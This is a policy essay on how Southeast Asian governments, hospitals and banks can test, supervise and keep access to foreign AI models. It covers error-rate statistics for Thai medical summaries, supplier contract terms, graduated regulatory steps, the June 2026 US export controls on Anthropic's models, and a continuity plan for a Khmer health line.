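Taking part in a test does not give a country control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what all ten members of the international network did in its three published joint exercises. Kenya moved from judging answers to writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, and its staff co-authored the agent report. But the institutes that led each exercise ran the models, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of them.

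Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African projects and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, funding and model access were at most partly independent. Indonesia or Laos could face the same limit in a regional laboratory run from Singapore. To prevent this, the laboratory could give every participating country its own accounts and computing budget, and the right to repeat a test and publish the result without asking Singapore or the developer.

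### A test on 500 Thai medical notes

Suppose a hospital in Chiang Mai wants to use a foreign model to summarise patients' notes. The hospital removes the names from 500 notes in Thai, and two doctors check each of the model's summaries against the original. They count an error, such as leaving out an allergy, as serious if it could change the patient's treatment. If each doctor spends five minutes on a note and costs $25 an hour, the checking costs about $2,100.

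The doctors find 15 serious errors in 500 notes, a rate of 3%. Another 500 notes would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 500), about 0.76 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 4.5%. The Wilson method, which works better for rare events, gives 1.8% to 4.9%. If the hospital writes 10,000 similar notes a year, it should expect between 180 and 490 serious errors.

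The interval accounts only for chance in which notes were selected, and only if they are a random sample of the hospital's work. If they all came from one ward, the result may not hold in others. The test also doesn't show whether the model is worse than the staff, because nobody counted the errors in summaries that doctors wrote themselves. If the doctors' error rate were 4%, the model might be an improvement.

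Error rates are harder to estimate for small groups. If 50 of the notes concerned children and contained four of the errors, the rate for children would be 8%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 19%. The hospital should test more children's notes before using the model on them. A type of error that never appeared in the test could still occur in as many as 0.6% of notes, or 60 a year.

The result applies to one version of the model. With separate samples, the hospital would need about 3,800 notes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2%. It can do better by giving both versions the same notes and having doctors examine the notes whose summaries differ. This requires the supplier to keep the old version running for a while after the update.

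### Supervision through banks

Bank regulators can already require this kind of test. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) turned the good practices from its 2024 review into formal guidelines for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that a bank remains accountable for AI in its services even if another company developed or operates it. In the draft guidelines, MAS expected banks to investigate suppliers, protect themselves by contract, plan for failures and keep monitoring the system, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*.

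Banks have until 7 October 2027 to prepare for the expectations on oversight and risk management, and another year for those on controls over an AI system's life cycle, which would normally include testing (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents. That guidance may come late because agents are spreading quickly. Meanwhile, banks can use a handbook that MAS published in March with a group of 24 financial firms.

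Like the earlier good practices, the guidelines are not binding, so MAS would still have to issue a notice to make every bank obtain the common dossier.

Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, published guidance on AI in banking in 2025. Its binding 2022 regulation on banks' information technology also requires banks to ensure that their technology suppliers give OJK access for examinations. OJK could therefore ask the Jakarta bank today for the test results behind its loan tool. It has less power over the Californian company, which may have a contract only with the software firm.

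### What to put in the contract

The terms that Kashyap wants in supplier contracts would fill part of this gap. He sets no periods, so the numbers here are suggestions.

| Term | Possible wording | Use to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of updates | 30 days' notice, with the old version available for 90 days afterwards | It can compare both versions on the same loan files |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours after the supplier discovers a fault that could affect the bank | It can recheck past refusals |
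| Cooperation with inspections | Answers to the regulator within ten working days | Inspectors hear from someone who knows the system |
| Right to suspend | Immediate suspension, with no fees while the fault lasts | It need not pay for a system it cannot safely use |

The Jakarta software firm cannot promise 30 days' notice if the Californian company gives it none. The bank should ask to see the terms between the two companies before it signs. If those terms are too weak, the bank can require the firm to keep a second model ready or to use an open-weight model that changes only when the firm changes it.

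OJK could help small lenders get these terms by publishing the four clauses and announcing that its inspectors will ask any bank without them to explain why. A supplier would then hear the same request from every bank in the country.

### Faults that only the developer can mend

Banks and hospitals can reasonably object that this system punishes them for other companies' mistakes. The Chiang Mai hospital did not train the model and cannot teach it to recognise Thai drug names. If regulators fined the hospital for each wrong summary, it might stop looking for errors, or go back to a slower method that was worse for patients.

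The hospital can still choose whether to use the model, for which patients, and with what checks, and its duties should match those choices. It should test the model before use, have a doctor review the summaries, report any errors, and limit or stop use when they appear. A hospital that does all this should face no penalty for a fault in the model, although an injured patient may still have a claim for compensation.

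The developer is responsible for repairing the system. One hospital's complaint may get a standard reply from a help desk, but a regulator that receives the same complaint from 20 hospitals can take it to the developer's named contact and set a deadline. Where the law does not apply to the developer, the regulator can only restrict what local institutions buy. Hospitals then lose a tool they may need, which is a strong reason for laws such as Malaysia's planned AI bill to require developers to make repairs.

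### A graduated response

Governments went from warning about Grok to fully blocking it within days, with few steps in between. A regulator with a published list of steps can start sooner, because the early steps do little harm if the regulator is wrong.

| Step | Evidence needed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | One credible report or failed test | The company answers within 14 days |
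| Correction deadline | A second tester repeats the fault on the same version | The company repairs it within, say, 30 days |
| Public notice | The deadline has passed, and the company has had a chance to reply | Users learn of the fault and how to avoid it |
| Exclusion from public purchasing | A written finding that the fault or missing information matters to public users | Ministries sign no new contracts for six months or until repair |
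| Limits on high-risk use | Results showing that the fault exceeds an acceptable rate in that use | Hospitals or banks stop that use but keep others |
| Fine | Proof that a particular company broke a legal duty | The company pays according to the harm and its revenue |
| Suspension | Serious continuing harm that lighter steps have not stopped | Sales or access stop, with prompt review by a judge |

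Regulators need not always follow this order. If a drug pump is giving double doses, the regulator should suspend it immediately and collect the rest of the evidence later. It could also fine a company that lies about its test results without taking the earlier steps first.

Governments should make more use of exclusion from public purchasing. A health ministry can stop buying from a Californian company without having any power over it, and people can keep using the product privately. The ministry should publish its criteria beforehand and apply them to local suppliers too, partly because the CPTPP and some other trade agreements regulate larger public contracts. It also needs an alternative supplier, or its own hospitals will suffer most. The threat of exclusion puts little pressure on a developer with no government customers in the country.

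The other steps depend on national law. Vietnam can already order a company to suspend or recall a system, but it lacks a scale of fines, which is one of the middle steps. Thailand and Indonesia would have to rely mainly on their health and financial regulators.

### Sharing the evidence

Suppose the Thai health ministry allows serious errors in no more than 2% of summaries. The hospital's interval of 1.8% to 4.9% includes that limit, and a model with an error rate of exactly 2% would still produce 15 or more errors in 500 notes about 8% of the time. This evidence is strong enough to justify a request for information, but not a restriction.

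Suppose three other hospitals test the same version on 1,500 more notes and find 45 serious errors. Together with the first hospital's results, that makes 60 serious errors in 2,000 notes. The rate is still 3%, but the confidence interval narrows to 2.3–3.8%, entirely above the limit. The ministry can now justify stopping unsupervised use of the summaries, although no single hospital's results would have been enough.

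The hospitals can combine their results only if they all count serious errors the same way. Each report should also give the exact model version, date, language, settings and number of attempts. In the 2026 exercise, the same prompt sometimes revealed the secret and sometimes did not, so testers should repeat important prompts, perhaps ten times, and report every outcome. They should also keep the original answers, because the developer may replace the model before an inspector arrives.

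Regulators in several countries could store these reports in one restricted database. Patients' names and working attack methods should stay with the authority that needs them, while other members receive the error rate, the affected version and advice on what to do. A regulator in Laos could then act on a Thai test, much as ASEAN members accept one another's inspections of medicine factories. The Thai results would justify asking the developer how the model performs in Lao, but the regulator would need a test on Lao notes before restricting the model in Laos.

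Each country also has to decide who will receive the reports. One candidate is the data protection authority, which already investigates companies. According to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are better placed to use this model, and authorities elsewhere would need more staff and money. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste have no general data protection law in force, so a central bank or health ministry would be a more practical choice there.

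## Preparing for refusal, withdrawal or loss of supply

A regulator can plan for a suspension it orders itself, but a hospital can also lose access to a foreign model because of a decision made in San Francisco, Hangzhou or Washington. This can happen in four ways.

| Event | Example | Likely warning | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer declines to enter a market | Meta withheld Llama 4 from developers in the EU in 2025 | Not needed, since nobody there depends on the model yet | Another supplier |
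| A developer withdraws over a rule | OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italians in 2023 | Whatever notice the contract requires | Time to switch |
| A developer limits its strongest model to chosen customers | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None, but existing services continue | A partner with access |
| The developer's own government stops it | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hours | A supplier under another government, or a downloaded model |

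A country's own rules can cause the first two events, but the last two can happen even to a country that requires nothing of AI companies. Those last two affected the whole region in 2026.

### The American controls of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models with hacking abilities above a threshold that the agencies would set using classified tests. Under the framework, developers could give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

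The law firm Fenwick described the 30 days as a review before public release and warned that companies relying on frontier models could get new capabilities late (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). The wait could be longer than 30 days, because under the order's wording that period comes before release to trusted partners, and ordinary customers get access after those partners.

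Ten days later the US Commerce Department used a much stronger power, national security export controls, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after launching Fable 5 (The Next Web, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Its other models remained available.

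In its letter, the government did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was.

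American customers got access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Four days later the department wrote that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The restored service would send some routine tasks, including coding, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026), so a bank that had tested Fable 5 in June needed to check in July which model was handling its requests.

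OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced similar but milder restrictions. Quartz (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked for a staggered release, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objected to making such restrictions the long-term default, partly because they kept the best tools from "global partners". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

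In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the result amounts to licensing. He says OpenAI's consent was hardly voluntary two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's models. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute.

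The legal basis for the June order was also doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export regulations were a strained fit, and the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. But Anthropic complied the same evening, so the weak legal case did not help customers in Manila.

The US administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. ASEAN members need an answer before they negotiate for tests of unreleased models, since a developer might agree to share a model and then find that Washington does not allow it.

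### Who had the restricted models

In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. JPMorgan Chase was one of them, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access to the model or were testing it, as Ngui, Wee and Li (2026) reported for Reuters. Banks in Singapore were meanwhile tightening their checks on AI tools because they feared hackers would soon find flaws faster.

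Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) told Parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that had it. Officials relied on published tests and on partners who could use the model. The ministry was also building its own security tools to avoid depending on any single outside party (MDDI, 2026). No other ASEAN government is publicly known to have obtained Mythos either.

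South Korea did better, since its internet security agency joined Anthropic's programme on 3 June and gained access to Mythos for defensive work, according to SAPinsider. The June order named Mythos 5 but not the earlier preview, so the agency may have kept its access throughout.

After the shutdown, a member of Singapore's Parliament asked how the country would secure frontier models against further American restrictions. The ministry replied on 7 July that research and cybersecurity benefited from such models but made up a small share of demand, and that capable models were already available for most other uses. It said it would keep working with several suppliers (MDDI (2026)). The reply fairly describes June, when a firm that lost Fable 5 could switch the same day to an older Claude model or to a competitor's model. It is less reassuring about cybersecurity, because an American bank with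 Mythos could find and repair weaknesses that its competitor in Singapore shared but did not know about.

Singapore has agreements with several AI companies. In May, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million in a memorandum with MDDI, and Google expanded its partnership with the government around the same time, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. On 12 June, the day of the American order, the media regulator IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways of getting frontier models for safety tests (The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026)). Anthropic followed in October with an agreement on testing standards and incident response (Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*). These agreements give officials contacts at the companies, but a company cannot promise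 to ignore an export order from its own government.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China each invite other countries into a group that could make supply more secure. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is meant to build supply chains for minerals, chips, energy and data centres among countries that Washington trusts. Singapore was among the first signatories, and the Philippines joined in 2026. Members may gain investment and easier access to American technology. In return, Washington expects them to protect sensitive technology and rely less on suppliers it considers risky, mostly Chinese ones.

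Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee access to models. Singapore signed six months before the June order, yet the order made no exception for Singaporeans. A government considering membership should ask for an exception for its citizens, or at least for a promise of notice before the United States cuts off a model that hospitals or banks already use. Indonesia and the Philippines could offer nickel in exchange, since they mine more of it than any other countries.

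China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology and experience, especially with developing countries. China pitched the organisation to governments in general, whereas Pax Silica is for selected partners. WAICO might attract Cambodia or Laos with training, infrastructure and help with models they can download. The likely drawback is political, because members would lend weight to a forum that China leads, and officials trained on Chinese systems may keep buying them.

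WAICO has no power to stop Beijing from restricting exports either. ASEAN members can reasonably take training and equipment from both sides, but should not count membership of either group as a backup supply. Members that use both also risk American displeasure, which can affect their trade in other goods.

### Substitutes and their own dependencies

In June, within about two weeks of the order, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models they presented as alternatives to Anthropic's (Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese companies. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argued that Chinese developers, already cheaper, could now also claim to be more reliable (Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic’s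 retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*).

Her argument is right about models that customers have downloaded, but it is much weaker for a chatbot running on Alibaba's computers, which the Chinese government could cut off as abruptly as Washington cut off Fable 5.

The table compares four substitutes for a leading American model. The hardware costs are rough and assume that a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour all year.

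| Substitute | Capability | Cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading American model | Similar | Similar price per use | The same government can stop it |
| A European company's hosted model, such as Mistral's | Behind on the hardest tasks | Price per use | The company and its government |
| A large Chinese open-weight model | Some months behind the leaders | About $210,000 a year for eight chips | Chips, and new versions from China |
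| A small regional model, such as SEA-LION | Far behind on hard tasks, better suited to local languages than its size suggests | About $26,000 a year for one chip | Chips, and foreign models to build on |

The number of chips a ministry needs depends on the size of the model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. No single chip holds that much, so the ministry needs about eight of the chips with the most memory, working together. A version of SEA-LION with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one chip. The ministry also has to pay engineers to keep either model running, and finding them may be harder than finding the money.

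SEA-LION, which is developed in Singapore, still depends on foreign companies. Its developers take open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and train them further on regional text. Nobody can take back the copies they already have, but if Google and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, the developers would have to keep using ageing models or pay for the expensive first stage of training themselves.

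Export controls can affect even users of open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says that governments can still act at the right chokepoints after a developer has published a model. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, because American companies design most of those used for AI.

HTX, a Singaporean public safety agency, has taken a sensible middle course. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Mistral, a French company, is providing it with infrastructure to run and fine-tune models, and a toolkit for building applications. An American export order on a particular American model would not shut that system down.

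### The case for putting access first

Some people think governments worry too much about controlling foreign AI and too little about keeping access to it. The political scientist Zenobia Chan, writing in The Straits Times in 2026, makes a careful case for this view in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*. She argues that for most people in the region, it matters less whether America or China builds the best model than whether they can afford a useful one, use it in their own language and rely on it next year.

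She describes four problems:

- Price: rich customers may get frontier models while everyone else makes do with "good enough" ones.
- Politics: countries that are neither America's enemies nor its priority markets may get new models late or with features missing.
- Language: a cheap model is little use to a clinic if it handles Khmer or Burmese badly.
- Switching: a system that was cheap to try can become very costly to leave once an agency has built its work around it.

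She proposes combining American, Chinese and other technologies without trying to reproduce the whole industry at home. For each task, she wants governments to choose the combination that offers acceptable capability, cost, openness, governance and reliability.

Dependence can also be a reason to demand more from suppliers. A hospital that would need six months to replace its model needs a law on notice periods much more than one that could switch in an afternoon, because a sudden withdrawal could harm its patients. On this view, a government should set its conditions early, before the country becomes more dependent.

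The disagreement is about whether imposing conditions drives suppliers away. The June shutdown does not settle this, since no Southeast Asian rule caused it. It does show that a country can lose access to a model even if it has demanded nothing of the developer, so leniency does not guarantee supply. Chan's own concerns about switching and reliability also support some conditions, such as advance notice of a withdrawal and a right to move data to another supplier.

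The two views conflict over heavier demands. If a withdrawal would cost a country $50 million, and a strict testing rule raised the yearly chance of one from 1% to 3%, the rule would cost the country an extra $1 million a year on average. It would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than that. If preparation cut the loss to $15 million, the same rule would cost $300,000 a year. Those who want strict conditions therefore have as much reason to pay for backups as those who want access above all.

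### A continuity plan for a health line in Khmer

Suppose Cambodia's health ministry runs a messaging service that answers 2,000 questions a day in Khmer. About 1,200 concern clinic hours, vaccines and directions, and 800 concern symptoms. An American company's hosted model drafts the answers, and four nurses take over the difficult conversations.

| Part of the plan | What the ministry arranges |
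|---|---|
| Second supplier | A company outside the United States answers 5% of routine questions every day |
| Exportable data | Every night the ministry saves its instructions to the model, clinic lists, conversation records and 500 test questions, in formats that any supplier can read |
| Notice period | The first supplier gives 180 days' notice of a withdrawal, and passes on any government order within an hour |
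| Fallback model | A downloaded model answers routine questions only |
| Switching time | At most four hours to the fallback, and five days to the second supplier |

The second supplier must be under a different government from the first, or one export order could cut off both. It should handle real questions from the start, because otherwise problems such as a missing password or a model that cannot read Khmer numerals may go unnoticed. If it fails the 500 test questions, the ministry should look for another supplier, perhaps a firm in the region running a Chinese open-weight model.

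The notice period helps if the supplier chooses to leave. It would not have helped in June, because the American order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, which was 4:21 a.m. on Saturday in Phnom Penh. The ministry should therefore hold at least one of its drills on a weekend, without warning.

In this example, a drill takes three hours. Staff need 20 minutes to notice that the main model has stopped, 30 to reach someone who may authorise the switch, 40 to redirect messages and 90 to check 50 answers from the fallback. Staff work takes up most of that time, so a faster computer would hardly help. Authorising the night supervisor to make the switch would save up to half an hour.

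The fallback model should not answer questions about symptoms, because a small model may get them wrong in Khmer. If a nurse can answer 80 of these questions a day, 800 a day will need ten nurses. The ministry has four on duty, so it has to name six more in the plan and get their clinics to agree beforehand. If six are not available, the service should ask people with less urgent symptoms to wait or visit a clinic.

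Keeping a fallback ready can cost more than using the main model. In June, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens (pieces of words sent to the model) and $30 per million output tokens (those it writes) for its strongest GPT-5.6 model. If each question uses 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, it costs 2.2 cents, or about $16,000 a year for the whole service. Keeping one chip ready for the fallback costs about $26,000 a year.

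The ministry would do better to share chips with other public services than to rent one only when it needs it, because many others would also want one on the morning of a shutdown. If twelve services kept three chips ready between them, each would pay about $6,500. They should buy enough capacity to run all twelve fallbacks at once, because an export order would affect them all on the same day.

### Why poorer members would pay more

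Much of the cost of switching suppliers is fixed. Comparing models, rewriting instructions, moving data and testing the answers takes about as long for Laos as for Indonesia, which has more than 30 times as many people to share the expense. The $26,000 for a chip might pay ten or more nurses for a year in Laos, but less than one in Singapore.

Substitutes are also likely to be worse in the languages of poorer members. Developers have far less text to train on in Khmer, Lao or Burmese than in Indonesian or Vietnamese, so a Lao clinic that moves to a smaller model may lose more accuracy than a Jakarta bank that does the same. When a developer can give access to only a few users, it will probably favour countries with safety institutes, large banks and local offices. These advantages may not be enough, since Singapore had a safety institute and large banks but did not get access to Mythos in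 the spring.

For now, poorer countries may lose less in total from a loss of access, because fewer of their services use advanced AI. A ministry in Dili that still answers questions by telephone can continue to do so without an AI model. This protection will shrink as governments automate, especially if they dismiss the staff who could have taken over.

A poorer country could also lose service because of a rule it never adopted. If Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam required a common dossier and a developer responded by closing its regional service, customers in Laos would lose it too. The three governments could reduce this risk by asking developers to commit to serving non-participating countries on existing terms for at least a year after any withdrawal. They should also let those countries use the shared fallback chips for free. Twelve chips would cost about $315,000 a year, which the three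 governments could easily afford, and free access would give their neighbours less reason to oppose the dossier.
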